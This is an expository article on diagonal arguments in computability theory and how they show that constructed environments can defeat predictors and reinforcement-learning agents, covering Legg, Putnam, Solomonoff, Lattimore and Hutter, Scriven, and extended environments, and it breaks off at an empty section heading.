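# Diagonal Arguments Against Resource-Bounded Agents: Can One Environment Defeat Agents of Every Size?

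## Agents, environments and the diagonal construction

A diagonal argument is a method of proof that takes a list of objects, such as infinite sequences or computer programs, and constructs a new object that differs from every item on the list in at least one place. Georg Cantor published the method in 1891, in a proof that no list can contain all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. Alan Turing applied it to computing machines in 1936, and computer scientists have used it ever since to show that no program can do certain tasks.

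The method also applies to agents, which are procedures that choose actions in response to what they observe. Given a full description of an agent, one can try to build an environment that computes the agent's next action and makes it the wrong one. This diagonal environment is built against one agent. A harder question is whether one fixed environment can do the same to many agents, such as every agent below a certain size. The answer depends on what "size" measures and whether the environment must be computable.

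### The interaction loop

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe agent and environment as two parties that take turns. The environment sends an observation $o_1$ together with a reward $r_1$, a number between 0 and 1. The agent replies with an action $a_1$, the environment answers with $o_2$ and $r_2$, and so on, which produces a history

$$o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 o_3 r_3 a_3 \ldots$$

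An agent is a procedure that maps the history so far to the next action, and an environment is a procedure that maps the actions so far to the next observation and reward. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, and the environment determines which actions earn it, so fully specifying the environment also specifies the task. Legg and Hutter wanted this generality for their score of machine intelligence, which sums an agent's expected reward over all computable environments and gives more weight to those with short programs.

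Their small example is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the agent guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2) and keeps both coins if it is right. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, and no strategy beats guessing 1 every round. If the coins are bent so that each lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81% of rounds, and an agent that always guesses 1 wins only 18% of them. An agent that counts past results would switch to 2.

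The loop assumes that agent and environment are separate and communicate only through actions and observations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes this as the typical assumption of single-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from rewards. A diagonal environment satisfies the assumption in form, since it exchanges only ordinary signals with the agent, but it runs a copy of the agent inside itself.

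### Guessing the next bit

Most of the proofs use a much simpler case of the loop. The environment emits a sequence of bits $x_1 x_2 x_3 \ldots$, and the agent, called a predictor, sees the first $k$ bits and guesses bit $k+1$. The predictor earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. On the sequence 010101…, a predictor that guesses the opposite of the last bit is right in every round once it has seen one bit.

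Proofs about the limits of predictors also apply to agents, because a prediction task is one kind of environment. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, argues that prediction is also central to reinforcement learning, since a learner has to predict which actions will bring reward. He concludes that limits on predictors are limits on reinforcement learners too. He gives his predictors unlimited time, storage and data, so none of their failures can come from a shortage of these.

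An environment may fix its bits in advance or choose each one in response to the predictor's guesses. The difference matters less when the predictor is deterministic, because its guesses then follow from the bits already emitted. Anyone who has the predictor's program can simulate the whole exchange beforehand and write down the resulting sequence.

### Computable sequences and total programs

A sequence of bits is computable if some program outputs the bits in order, taking finitely many steps for each. The sequence 010101… and the binary digits of π are both computable. An infinite sequence of fair coin tosses is typically not computable, because it follows no rule that a program could contain. Legg and Hutter still count a coin-tossing environment as computable, because a program can calculate the probabilities of the tosses, though not their outcomes.

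For agents, the corresponding condition is that the program be total, meaning that it halts on every input. A predictor that repeats the last bit it saw is plainly total, but other cases are less clear. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, describe a program that searches for twin primes (primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) and prints one digit for each pair it finds. If there are infinitely many pairs, the program keeps printing digits forever. Otherwise it finds the last pair and then searches forever without printing anything more. A predictor that had to find the $k$-th pair before guessing bit $k$ would be total if and only if there are infinitely many pairs, which nobody has proved or disproved.

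Only total programs count as computable agents. Without this condition, an environment that runs the agent's program to compute the agent's next guess might run forever and never output its next bit.

### Program length

The program length of an object, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $U$ is the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter compare a string of a trillion 0s with a long irregular one. A very short program can print the 0s by looping a trillion times. The irregular string usually has no program much shorter than one that contains the string itself. This is because there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one string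 in a thousand can have such a short program.

The choice of reference machine affects program length only up to a constant. Suppose a 2,000-bit program lets machine B imitate machine A. Then anything with a 500-bit program on A has a program of about 2,500 bits on B, and anything with a million-bit program on A has one of about 1,002,000 bits on B. The extra 2,000 bits make little difference to long programs but can exceed the length of very short ones, which is why theorems about program length are stated "up to a constant".

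### The diagonal construction, twice

Cantor's argument needs only a table. Write any list of infinite binary sequences, one per row:

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| Sequence 2 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | … |
| Sequence 3 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | … |
| Sequence 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | … |
| Flipped diagonal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |

The $n$-th bit of the bottom row is the $n$-th bit of the $n$-th sequence, flipped from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The bottom row therefore differs from sequence 1 at bit 1, from sequence 2 at bit 2, and so on, so it appears nowhere on the list. Adding it as a new row does not complete the list, because the longer list has its own flipped diagonal, which is also missing.

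The halting problem is to write a program that decides, for any program and any input, whether that program eventually halts on that input. If such a decider existed, we could build a program $q$ that takes a program $p$ as input and uses the decider to check whether $p$ halts when given its own text. If $p$ would halt, $q$ loops forever; otherwise, $q$ halts. When $q$ is given its own text, it therefore halts exactly if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so no such decider exists.

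Hamkins and Nenu show that this proof, which textbooks credit to Turing, is not in his 1936 paper. The self-referential argument about halting appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and Martin Davis named the halting problem. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and he proved that no program can decide whether a machine will keep printing digits without end, or whether it will ever print a given symbol. Hamkins and Nenu still find it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because the symbol-printing question is equivalent to the halting problem.

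A list of all the computable sequences exists in the abstract, because every computable sequence has a program and programs can be put in order. Flipping the diagonal of this list gives a sequence that is not on it and is therefore not computable. Turing's *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) traces this to the need to pick out the programs that keep printing forever before calculating the diagonal. If a program could do that, the flipped diagonal would be computable and would have to be on the list, which is a contradiction. Someone who wrongly assumes that the flipped diagonal is computable would instead conclude that the computable sequences cannot be listed, and the same mistake is easy to make about agents.

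Turing worried that a proof by flipping digits might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he gave another that copies the diagonal unchanged. A hypothetical machine tests programs one by one, keeps those that print forever, and prints the diagonal of their outputs. Eventually it reaches its own program. To find the digit it should print there, it has to run itself up to that same digit, which restarts the same calculation, so it never prints the digit.

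Cantor's proof and the halting proof both involve computing the entry on the diagonal and flipping it. For halting, the table has a row for each program and a column for each program used as input, with "halts" or "runs forever" in each cell, and $q$ reverses the entry for a program run on its own text. In a diagonal environment, the entry is the agent's next action, and the environment flips it by rewarding a different action. As Legg remarks, inverting a single bit takes very little time or memory under any reasonable measure. Computing the entry takes nearly all of the time and memory, and it is the only step that might never finish.

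### Three claims about who can defeat whom

To defeat an agent, in the weakest sense that matters here, is to make it fail infinitely often. Three claims about defeat sound alike and need different proofs:

1. The per-agent claim: for every agent there is an environment that defeats it.
2. The per-bound claim: for every resource bound there is one environment that defeats all agents below the bound.
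3. The universal claim: there is one environment that defeats all agents.

The per-agent, per-bound and universal claims differ in what the environment's designer knows before building it. Under the per-agent claim, the designer knows the agent. Under the per-bound claim, the designer knows only the resource bound, and under the universal claim, the designer knows neither. Similarly, for every whole number there is a larger one, and for every bound there is a number larger than everything below it, but no number is larger than all numbers. This analogy doesn't establish which claims are true of agents, but it does show that a proof of the per-agent claim is not yet a proof of anything stronger. Each claim also has a version that requires a computable environment and a version that does not, and one can be true while the other is false.

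"Resource bound" is ambiguous too, because an agent's size can mean its program length, its running time or its memory. A program can be small by one of these measures and large by another. A short program can print a trillion 0s, but it needs at least a trillion steps, while a program that looks up its answers in an enormous stored table is long but can be fast. How hard it is to establish the per-bound claim depends on which measure is bounded.

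A bound on program length leaves only finitely many agents, fewer than $2^n$ below $n$ bits. But some of them may run for an extraordinarily long time before each action, and Turing proved that no general test can tell a slow program from one that never answers. A bound on running time leaves infinitely many agents, because one can always pad a program with instructions it never uses. The environment can, however, cut off any simulation when the limit expires. For this, it needs more time than the agents have. An agent with $m$ bits of memory can be in at most $2^m$ internal states, and an environment needs memory of its own to track the agent.

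### How badly an agent fails

A predictor that guesses 0 in every round is wrong in every round on the sequence 1111…, which is the most severe kind of defeat. Its guesses are still informative, because reversing them gives a perfect forecast of the sequence.

The same predictor makes ten mistakes in the first thousand rounds of a sequence with 1s only at positions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its accuracy is 99% and keeps improving, but it fails infinitely often because there is always another 1 ahead. It therefore doesn't learn to predict the sequence in Legg's sense, which requires every guess to be right from some round onwards, even if nobody can tell when that round has come. An agent that provably fails infinitely often may still do very well by any practical standard.

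Doing no better than guessing lies between these two. On 010101…, the predictor that always guesses 0 is right half the time, as a coin toss would be. This notion is needed for agents that use randomness. A predictor that tosses a fair coin for each guess has an even chance of being right whatever the next bit is, so no sequence can guarantee that it fails every round. Against such agents, an environment can at most keep the chance of a correct guess from rising noticeably above one half.

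## Computability proofs: an environment built to defeat one agent

The per-agent claim, that every agent has an environment that defeats it, can be proved in a few lines. Legg proves it for predictors, showing that for each predictor there is a sequence on which it is wrong in every round. The program that generates this sequence is at most slightly longer than the predictor's own.

### Flipping every guess

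Let $p$ be a computable predictor, and let $p(x_1 \ldots x_k)$ be its guess after the bits $x_1 \ldots x_k$. Its first guess, before any bit has arrived, is $p(\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ stands for the empty string. Now define a sequence $\omega$ bit by bit:

$$x_1 = 1 - p(\lambda), \qquad x_2 = 1 - p(x_1), \qquad x_3 = 1 - p(x_1 x_2), \qquad \ldots$$

Subtracting a bit from 1 flips it, so every bit of the sequence is the opposite of the guess. For example, suppose a predictor guesses 0 at the start and afterwards guesses the previous bit. Its first guess is 0, so $x_1 = 1$. It then guesses 1, so $x_2 = 0$, and then 0, so $x_3 = 1$. The diagonal sequence is 101010…, and the predictor gets every bit wrong.

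The sequence is computable because $p$ is total. Each new bit takes one run of $p$, which always halts, and one flip.

For the program length, take the shortest program for the predictor and wrap it in a loop that flips each guess, emits the result and feeds it back as the next observed bit. The text of the loop is the same whichever predictor sits inside it, so it adds a constant number of bits $c$:

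$$K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$$

If the loop takes 300 bits, a 10,000-bit predictor gets every bit wrong on some sequence that a program of at most 10,300 bits can print. A much shorter program may also print it. For example, a predictor might store a million irregular bits for use in some rare situation and otherwise always guess 0. If that situation never arises on 1111…, then 1111… is the predictor's diagonal sequence, and a tiny program prints it.

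### Predictors that give probabilities

A predictor that tosses coins has no definite guess to reverse, so Legg's environment simulates it long enough to estimate how likely it is to guess 1, then outputs the bit it is less likely to guess. The estimate can be made arbitrarily accurate, so the predictor's chance of guessing correctly is never noticeably above one half. The sequence is still computable because the environment calculates the probabilities without tossing coins.

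The same construction applies to a forecaster that announces probabilities, and it came up in 1985 when the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid debated whether any forecasting system could stay calibrated on every sequence. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days when it gives a 70% chance of rain. Legg credits Dawid with the observation that every statistical forecasting system is miscalibrated on some sequences. The diagonal sequence is one of these, because the environment emits a 0 whenever the forecaster gives 1 a probability of 70%, so none of those rounds produce a 1. If the forecaster lowers the probability to 30%, the environment emits a 1 every time. Legg's bound on program length adds a result about how complex such sequences have to be, which Dawid did not consider.

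### Putnam's argument against Carnap

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had used a diagonal argument of this kind two decades earlier. His target was Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to build an inductive logic: a function that gives the degree to which any body of evidence confirms any hypothesis. Putnam wrote his essay in the mid-1950s, and it appeared in 1963 in a volume devoted to Carnap's work. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, reconstructs it as a conflict between two demands:

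- If the data follow a computable pattern, the function's probability for the next bit of the pattern should converge to 1.
- The function itself should be computable, since otherwise it would be of no use to anybody.

No function meets both conditions. For any computable function, we can construct a computable pattern one bit at a time by computing the probability the function assigns to the next bit being 1, then choosing 0 if that probability exceeds one half and 1 otherwise. The function therefore never assigns the pattern's next bit a probability above one half.

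The pattern can be simple even for one of Carnap's own proposals. After $t$ bits, of which $n$ were 1s, the rule gives the next bit a probability of $(n+1)/(t+2)$ of being 1. This probability starts at 1/2, so the environment emits a 1. It then rises to 2/3, so the environment emits a 0, which brings it back to 1/2. The cycle repeats, again producing 101010… The rule uses the number of 1s but not their order, so it never learns the alternation.

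Putnam's original version did not require the function to be fully computable, only that, after any history, one can compute how many further 1s in a row would raise the probability of another 1 above one half. Such a number must exist, because any history followed by 1s forever is a computable pattern, which the function has to learn. An environment can therefore compute this number, emit that many 1s, then emit a single 0, and repeat. The function may predict well in most rounds, but it gives the wrong bit a probability above one half infinitely often, so it never converges.

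Carnap accepted that the two demands were incompatible. He found computability fairly plausible and gave up convergence, arguing that a true hypothesis might always have a simpler rival that fits the data equally well. Putnam thought that scientists could meet both demands by keeping a list of proposed hypotheses and predicting with the earliest one that still fits the data. This method is computable given the list, and it settles on the true hypothesis if someone ever proposes it.

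Sterkenburg, building on a critique by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, considers this the weak point of Putnam's case. A list that contains every computable hypothesis is incomputable, so the method meets both demands only with outside help, and Carnap's functions could get the same help. Once somebody specifies where the hypotheses come from, the method is a fixed predictor like any other, so it either misses some computable pattern or is incomputable. Sterkenburg argues that science as a whole faces the same dilemma. I find his criticism convincing, because the diagonal construction assumes only that the predictor's output is computable.

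### Why Solomonoff's predictor escapes

Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor in 1964 that does learn every computable sequence. It combines the forecasts of all computable forecasters. If $\mu_i(x)$ is the probability that forecaster $i$ gives to a whole string $x$, and $w_i$ is a positive weight, the mixture gives $x$ the probability

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\, \mu_i(x)$$

and its forecast that the next bit is 1 is the ratio $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$. The weights add up to at most 1.

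*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) measures the mixture's errors by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the bit that occurred. In base 2, the loss is 0 bits for a certain and correct forecast and 1 bit for a fifty-fifty forecast. Since $\xi(x) \ge w_i\,\mu_i(x)$, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of forecaster $i$ by at most $-\log_2 w_i$, on every sequence and over any number of rounds. For a computable sequence, one of the forecasters runs the sequence's program and has zero loss. If its weight is 1/1024, the mixture's total loss is at most 10 bits, so the mixture gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less in at most ten rounds.

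On its own diagonal sequence, the mixture loses at least 1 bit in every round, so its total loss eventually exceeds any such limit. The diagonal sequence therefore cannot be computable. The mixture cannot be computable either, because computing its forecasts would be enough to compute the sequence. Solomonoff's predictor still fails on this sequence, and it escapes Putnam's argument only because the sequence lies outside the class it is guaranteed to learn.

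The calculation fails because it needs a list of forecasters that no program can produce. A set of total programs is a listable class if a single program can print its members one after another, without including any program that fails to halt. The set of all total programs is not listable, by the same diagonal argument that Turing applied to the computable sequences. Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's approach rigorous by also admitting programs that may stop producing output. A program can list these and approximate their weighted sum from below with increasing values.

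But a forecast is a ratio of two such sums, and the ratio of two rising numbers can rise or fall. Sterkenburg uses runs of 1s broken by single 0s, as in Putnam's original argument, to show that even this version's forecasts lack approximations that only rise. They are only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but with no way to tell how close they are. Anyone using the predictor has to stop at some estimate. Stopping by a computable rule gives a computable predictor, which has a computable diagonal sequence.

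### The hard-coded agent

No computable sequence defeats every agent. Legg's proof takes any computable sequence $\omega$ and builds a predictor from the shortest program $q$ that prints it. The predictor counts the $k$ bits it has seen, runs $q$ until it has printed $k+1$ bits, and guesses the last of them, so it is never wrong. This hard-coded agent consists of $q$ and a few fixed instructions, so its program length is at most $K(\omega) + c'$ for another constant $c'$.

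Every diagonal sequence is computable, so it too has a hard-coded agent that predicts it perfectly. If both constants are 300 bits, a 10,000-bit predictor has a diagonal sequence generated by a program of at most 10,300 bits, and a predictor of at most 10,600 bits predicts that whole sequence correctly. The longer predictor's guesses depend only on how many bits it has seen, so flipping every bit of $\omega$ gives its own diagonal sequence, on which it fails in every round.

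Legg's construction limits the length of the hard-coded agent, but that agent may still be long, so one sequence may still defeat all predictors below a given length. The construction also does not cover incomputable sequences. For these, the universal claim is true in the weakest sense, because every computable predictor errs infinitely often on every incomputable sequence. If a computable predictor were right about such a sequence from round $m$ onwards, a program containing the first $m$ bits and the predictor could print the whole sequence, which would make the sequence computable.

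An environment could also defeat every agent by waiting for each guess and then announcing the opposite bit. No guess can win that game, so we learn nothing about an agent from its losses. A defeat is informative only if some other choice would have scored higher. The diagonal sequence meets this condition because the opposite guess would have been right in every round.

### Agents that act

Both constructions also work for agents that choose actions to get reward. The diagonal environment computes the agent's next action and gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. Conversely, an agent that contains the program of a deterministic environment can search ahead through the possible sequences of actions. If it discounts later rewards at a constant rate, distant rewards add little to the total, so a finite search can bring it as close to the best possible result as desired.

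Unlike a wrong guess about a bit, a wrong action can do permanent damage. For example, an environment might have two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 in every later round and the other to a reward of 0 forever. A second environment swaps the doors. Every deterministic agent, however large or fast, fails forever in one of these two environments, and neither environment has to simulate anything. Each environment defeats agents of every size, but only those that pick the wrong door.

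In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) exclude such accidents by comparing the agent's expected future reward with the best that any agent could still obtain from the same position. An agent behind the wrong door counts as optimal, because nothing it could do would help. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) makes the same point about traps in general.

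Let $V^*_\mu(h_t)$ be the best obtainable value in environment $\mu$ after the history $h_t$, and $V^\pi_\mu(h_t)$ the value that agent $\pi$ obtains, both discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between them shrinks to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap does:

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left[ V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t) \right] = 0$$

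The weak standard permits infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as they take up a vanishing fraction of the rounds.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic computable agent meets even the weak standard in the class of all deterministic computable environments. Their proof again uses the diagonal environment, where the agent earns 0 in every round although 1 is available, so the average gap is 1, the largest possible. They note that the argument contains no new idea and cite Legg for it.

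Their other impossibility results do not depend on the agent being computable. For any computable way of discounting, no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. The proof starts with an environment in which "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop playing long unbroken runs of "down", say after round $T$. A run is long if it covers the first quarter of the agent's discounted future, or about 29 rounds if each round counts 1% less than the one before. A second environment is the same except that, after round $T$, a long run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". The agent sees no difference between the two environments, so it never plays a long run after round $T$ and never unlocks the reward. Its value stays at most 1/2, while an agent that switched to "down" for good would have at least 3/4.

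This second environment contains the number $T$ but not the agent's program. It therefore defeats every agent that would have stopped making long runs of "down" by round $T$ in the original environment. An agent that explores at random has no such fixed round. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) describe an agent that explores more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that it meets the strong standard with probability 1 in all computable probabilistic environments, if it looks only a bounded distance ahead.

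Whether an agent can meet the weak standard also depends on how far ahead it looks. If the weight of round $k$ is $1/(k(k+1))$, an agent at round $t$ places about half of its remaining weight beyond round $2t$, so its horizon grows with its age. Lattimore and Hutter show that no deterministic agent, computable or not, is then weakly asymptotically optimal. Under geometric discounting, where each round counts a fixed fraction less than the last, they construct an incomputable agent that meets the standard. It acts as if it were in the first environment that fits its history, from a list of all computable environments, and it explores at random in bursts that become longer and less frequent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a limit-computable agent can meet the weak standard under a condition on the horizon. Solomonoff's predictor has the same level of computability.

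Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether a computable agent with access to random numbers could meet the weak standard, though they think it unlikely. Legg's treatment of probabilistic predictors appears to rule this out. An environment that estimates the agent's action probabilities, and gives a reward of 1 only for the action it judges less likely, limits a two-action agent to an expected reward of about one half per round, even though a reward of 1 is always available.

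They also doubt that the result matters much in practice, because the diagonal environment is just one environment, about as complex as the agent, and the world does not generally seem adversarial. The exception they name is an environment that is itself a learning agent, which could lead to an unlimited arms race in complexity.

### Who finishes calculating first

Philosophers had already debated this kind of contest. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) imagined a person who wants above all to falsify any prediction of his choice. The person has all the predictor's information and enough computing power to derive the prediction from it, so he calculates the prediction and does something else. Scriven concluded that nobody can rationally predict the choice, even if every event has a cause. The person plays the part of the diagonal environment, and Scriven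 noted that a computer could too, because the motive is simple to program.

Scriven thought that more knowledge would not solve the predictor's problem. He compared the situation with Gödel's theorem, which shows that certain formal systems always contain an unprovable formula, however much one strengthens them. Additional information makes some choices predictable, but once the person has it too, there are new choices that the predictor cannot foresee. The predictor also cannot win by reversing his forecast at the last moment, because the person duplicates his final forecast.

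Lewis and Richardson, in their 1966 reply *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden assumption in the argument. The predictor's failure is significant only if he had enough time to finish his calculation, and the person, whom they call the avoider, must have enough time to duplicate it. But each one's task grows with the amount of calculation the other does. Scriven needs a pair of amounts that lets both finish, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that such a pair exists.

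A predictor and an avoider cannot each work by running the other's whole calculation, because each would need more steps than the other. If both try, neither ever produces an output, much as Turing's machine stalled when it reached its own program. Legg's proofs avoid this problem because only one side simulates the other. The diagonal environment runs a predictor that halts on its own, and the hard-coded agent runs a sequence program that also halts on its own.

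Scriven could instead suppose that the avoider has unlimited time and does not choose until he has finished calculating. Lewis and Richardson answered that the predictor could have unlimited time as well, and both might calculate forever. They accepted that for every predictor there is some avoider who defeats him, but not that a single avoider could defeat every predictor. They also allowed an avoider any finite limit on calculation, "no matter how high". An avoider with a high enough limit could therefore outcalculate every predictor held to some lower limit, provided he knows which predictor he faces.

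## Environments that take the agent as input

Legg's diagonal environment contains the program of the agent it defeats, so his bound on its length grows with the agent. The length stays fixed if the agent's program arrives as an input instead. Let $D$ be a procedure that receives the program $p$ of a deterministic total agent, the history $h$, and the action $a$ that the agent has just taken. It runs $p$ on $h$ and pays the reward

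$$D(p, h, a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a = p(h) \\ 1 & \text{if } a \neq p(h) \end{cases}$$

An agent that runs $p$ always takes the action $p(h)$, so it earns 0 in every round. $D$ consists only of instructions for running a program and comparing two actions. If these take 300 bits, $D$ defeats both a thousand-bit agent and a trillion-bit agent without getting any longer. Its running time does grow with the agent's, because $D$ has to repeat the agent's whole calculation.

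### One procedure, many environments

$D$ gives a uniform proof of the per-agent claim, that each agent is defeated by some environment, but it doesn't prove the universal claim, that one environment defeats all agents. An ordinary environment receives only actions, while $D$ also takes the agent's program $p$ as input. Fixing $p$ turns $D$ into an ordinary environment $D_p$, which differs from agent to agent. For example, $D_p$ rewards playing 1 if the agent always plays 0, and rewards playing 0 if the agent always plays 1. Each of these two agents earns the maximum reward in the other's environment.

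An ordinary environment cannot force an agent to reveal its program through its actions. Suppose the environment reads the first few thousand actions as the text of a program $q$, and afterwards gives a reward of 1 for any action that $q$ would not take. The agent can send the program "always play 0" and then play 1 forever, so it receives a reward of 1 in every later round. If it sends a program that never halts, the environment never delivers another reward.

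Watching the agent doesn't reveal its program either. "Always play 0" and "play 0 for a million rounds, then play 1" behave identically for the first million rounds, as do infinitely many other programs.

### Agents that never halt and agents that simulate back

$D$ cannot give any reward until $p$ returns an answer, so it works only on total programs. The operator of $D$ has no general way to check whether a given program is total.

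An agent might also try to predict the reward $D$ would give for each action and choose an action with reward 1. $D$ is short and fixed, so the agent can contain a copy of it, and the agent can obtain its own text by a standard trick. But the agent then runs $D$, which runs the agent, which runs $D$ again. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, describes the result as an infinite loop. As with Lewis and Richardson's predictor and avoider, neither side produces an output, and the agent has not beaten $D$ because it is no longer total.

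A time limit on one side breaks the loop, but the side that stops first loses. If the agent abandons its simulation after a million steps and takes a default action, it is total again, so $D$ runs it to the end and gives it a reward of 0. If $D$ instead cuts off the agent's program after a million steps and assumes a default action, an agent with more time can simulate $D$, including the cut-off, and then take an action that earns a reward.

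Demski and Garrabrant discuss one way for programs to predict each other without the loop. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program halts. Ordinarily, an oracle for one type of machine cannot answer questions about machines that use that same oracle. A reflective oracle can, because it randomises its answer wherever a definite answer would produce a contradiction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on reflective oracles to describe agents that predict both the world and their own actions, and whose predictions of one another are consistent. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, agents based on reflective oracles need unlimited processing power. They are therefore not computable, and don't give a computable agent any way past $D$.

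### Matching pennies

An agent can use the randomness without the oracle. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Let the agent win a point if the coins match, and the environment if they differ. If the agent shows heads with probability $s$ and the environment independently shows heads with probability $r$, the agent's chance of winning the round is

$$sr + (1-s)(1-r)$$

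With $s = 1/2$ this equals $1/2$ whatever $r$ is, so the agent wins an average of 500 rounds in 1,000 even if the environment has the agent's complete program and unlimited time. With any other value of $s$, the environment can push that average lower. At $s = 0.6$, for example, it can always show tails, and the agent then wins only 40% of the rounds on average.

In the same game, an agent might choose between two actions by tossing a coin. $D$'s copy of the agent tosses a separate coin, which matches the agent's half the time, so the agent earns a reward of 1 in about half the rounds. $D$ is less effective when there are more actions. An agent that picks uniformly among ten actions differs from the copy 90% of the time and earns a reward of 1 in 90% of rounds. To limit such an agent to 10%, an environment has to reward only one action, the one the agent is least likely to take.

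This protection depends on a coin that the environment cannot predict. Many programs calculate their "random" choices from a stored starting number, and $D$ can repeat that calculation exactly. A true coin also has a drawback, because the agent still wins only half the rounds when the environment shows heads every time.

### Extended environments

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, turned procedures like $D$ into a general class. Call an observation together with its reward a percept, written $x$, and write $y$ for an action and $\pi$ for the agent. An ordinary environment calculates the next percept from the history alone, while an extended environment also receives the agent:

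$$x_{n+1} = \mu(x_1 y_1 \ldots x_n y_n) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad x_{n+1} = \mu(\pi,\, x_1 y_1 \ldots x_n y_n)$$

$D$ uses this input only to compute what the agent does after the actual history. An extended environment may also compute what the agent would do after any other history, including one that could never occur.

In one of their examples, a button appears in a quarter of the rounds, and the agent gets $+1$ for pushing it and $-1$ for leaving it alone. In the remaining rounds there is no button, and the agent's action doesn't affect its reward. The environment simulates the agent with a button added to the latest observation, then gives the real agent $-1$ if the simulated agent pushes the button and $+1$ if it doesn't. Pushing every button therefore yields an average of $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$ per round, and never pushing yields $+0.5$, even though every actual push is rewarded.

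An ordinary environment can't produce the same effect by rewinding itself and sending the agent down a second path. Unlike the simulated copy, the agent would remember the first path, and that memory might change what it does on the second.

Alexander and colleagues want to measure self-reflection, by which they mean acting partly on considerations of one's own hypothetical behaviour. They compare an extended environment to a game whose rules depend on the contents of a box that players may open for free. Players who look inside have an advantage, and here the box contains the player. Their score follows Legg and Hutter's, with extended environments in the sum:

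$$\Upsilon_{ext}(\pi) = \sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's total reward. The sum covers only computable environments in which every computable agent's total reward lies between −1 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the procedure that takes the agent's program as input, so it doesn't include the length of that program.

Two agents can behave identically in every ordinary environment and still get different scores in an extended one. Let the first agent always play $a$. Let the second do the same, except that it plays $b$ after one particular history that begins with the action $b$. Since neither agent ever opens with $b$, that history never occurs. But an extended environment can compute what each agent would do after it, and give an initial reward of 1 if the agent would play $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the first agent gets 1 and the second gets 0.

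The example shows that the score depends on hypothetical behaviour. It is less certain that a high score requires self-reflection, because an agent that never pushes anything gets the best average in the button game without considering itself. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that simple agents can do well in simple environments by luck. Their claim is about average performance over the whole class, and they support it with an informal argument rather than a theorem. To turn the two-agent example into a difference in total score, they also had to choose a reference machine that puts almost all the weight on that one environment.

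### Whether the test is fair

One objection is that $D$ punishes an agent merely for being that agent. Decision theorists have a notion of fairness that helps here. A problem is fair if the payoff depends only on what the agent does or would do, regardless of its reasoning. An environment that fines every program written in a certain programming language is unfair. Newcomb's problem, a disputed case, is fair by this definition. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and nothing if it predicts that the agent will also take a second box containing $1,000. Any agent that would take only the closed box gets the million, whatever its reasons.

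Extended environments are fair in this sense by definition, because Alexander and colleagues require a computable one to respond identically to any two programs that implement the same agent. $D$ also meets this requirement, since its response depends only on the agent's choices. Yet no choice wins, because an agent that notices the pattern and switches to the other action is a different agent with a different program, and $D$ now simulates that program. A deterministic agent actually receives the same rewards as it would in an environment that always gives a reward of 0.

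The objection is therefore sound against $D$ as a single test for all agents, but its effect is small. Every deterministic computable agent gets a total reward of 0 in $D$, so $D$ adds nothing to these agents' $\Upsilon_{ext}$ and doesn't change their ranking.

The objection fails against the ordinary environment $D_p$. Once $p$ is fixed, the rewards depend only on the actions, whichever agent takes them. The hard-coded agent for $D_p$ earns 1 in every round. Building $D_p$ around one particular agent affects how likely such an environment is to arise, but that agent still fails in it.

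Alexander and colleagues propose modifying an agent to repeat its first action whenever the history contains an action it would not have taken, and they expect this to help in many extended environments. An environment could punish exactly this behaviour, but they call such environments "contrived and unnatural" and hope that these require long programs and so receive little weight. That reply works for $D_p$ if its shortest program is about as long as the agent's, but not for $D$, whose program is short. They also concede that nobody knows what would make a reference machine natural.

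### Agents inside their environment

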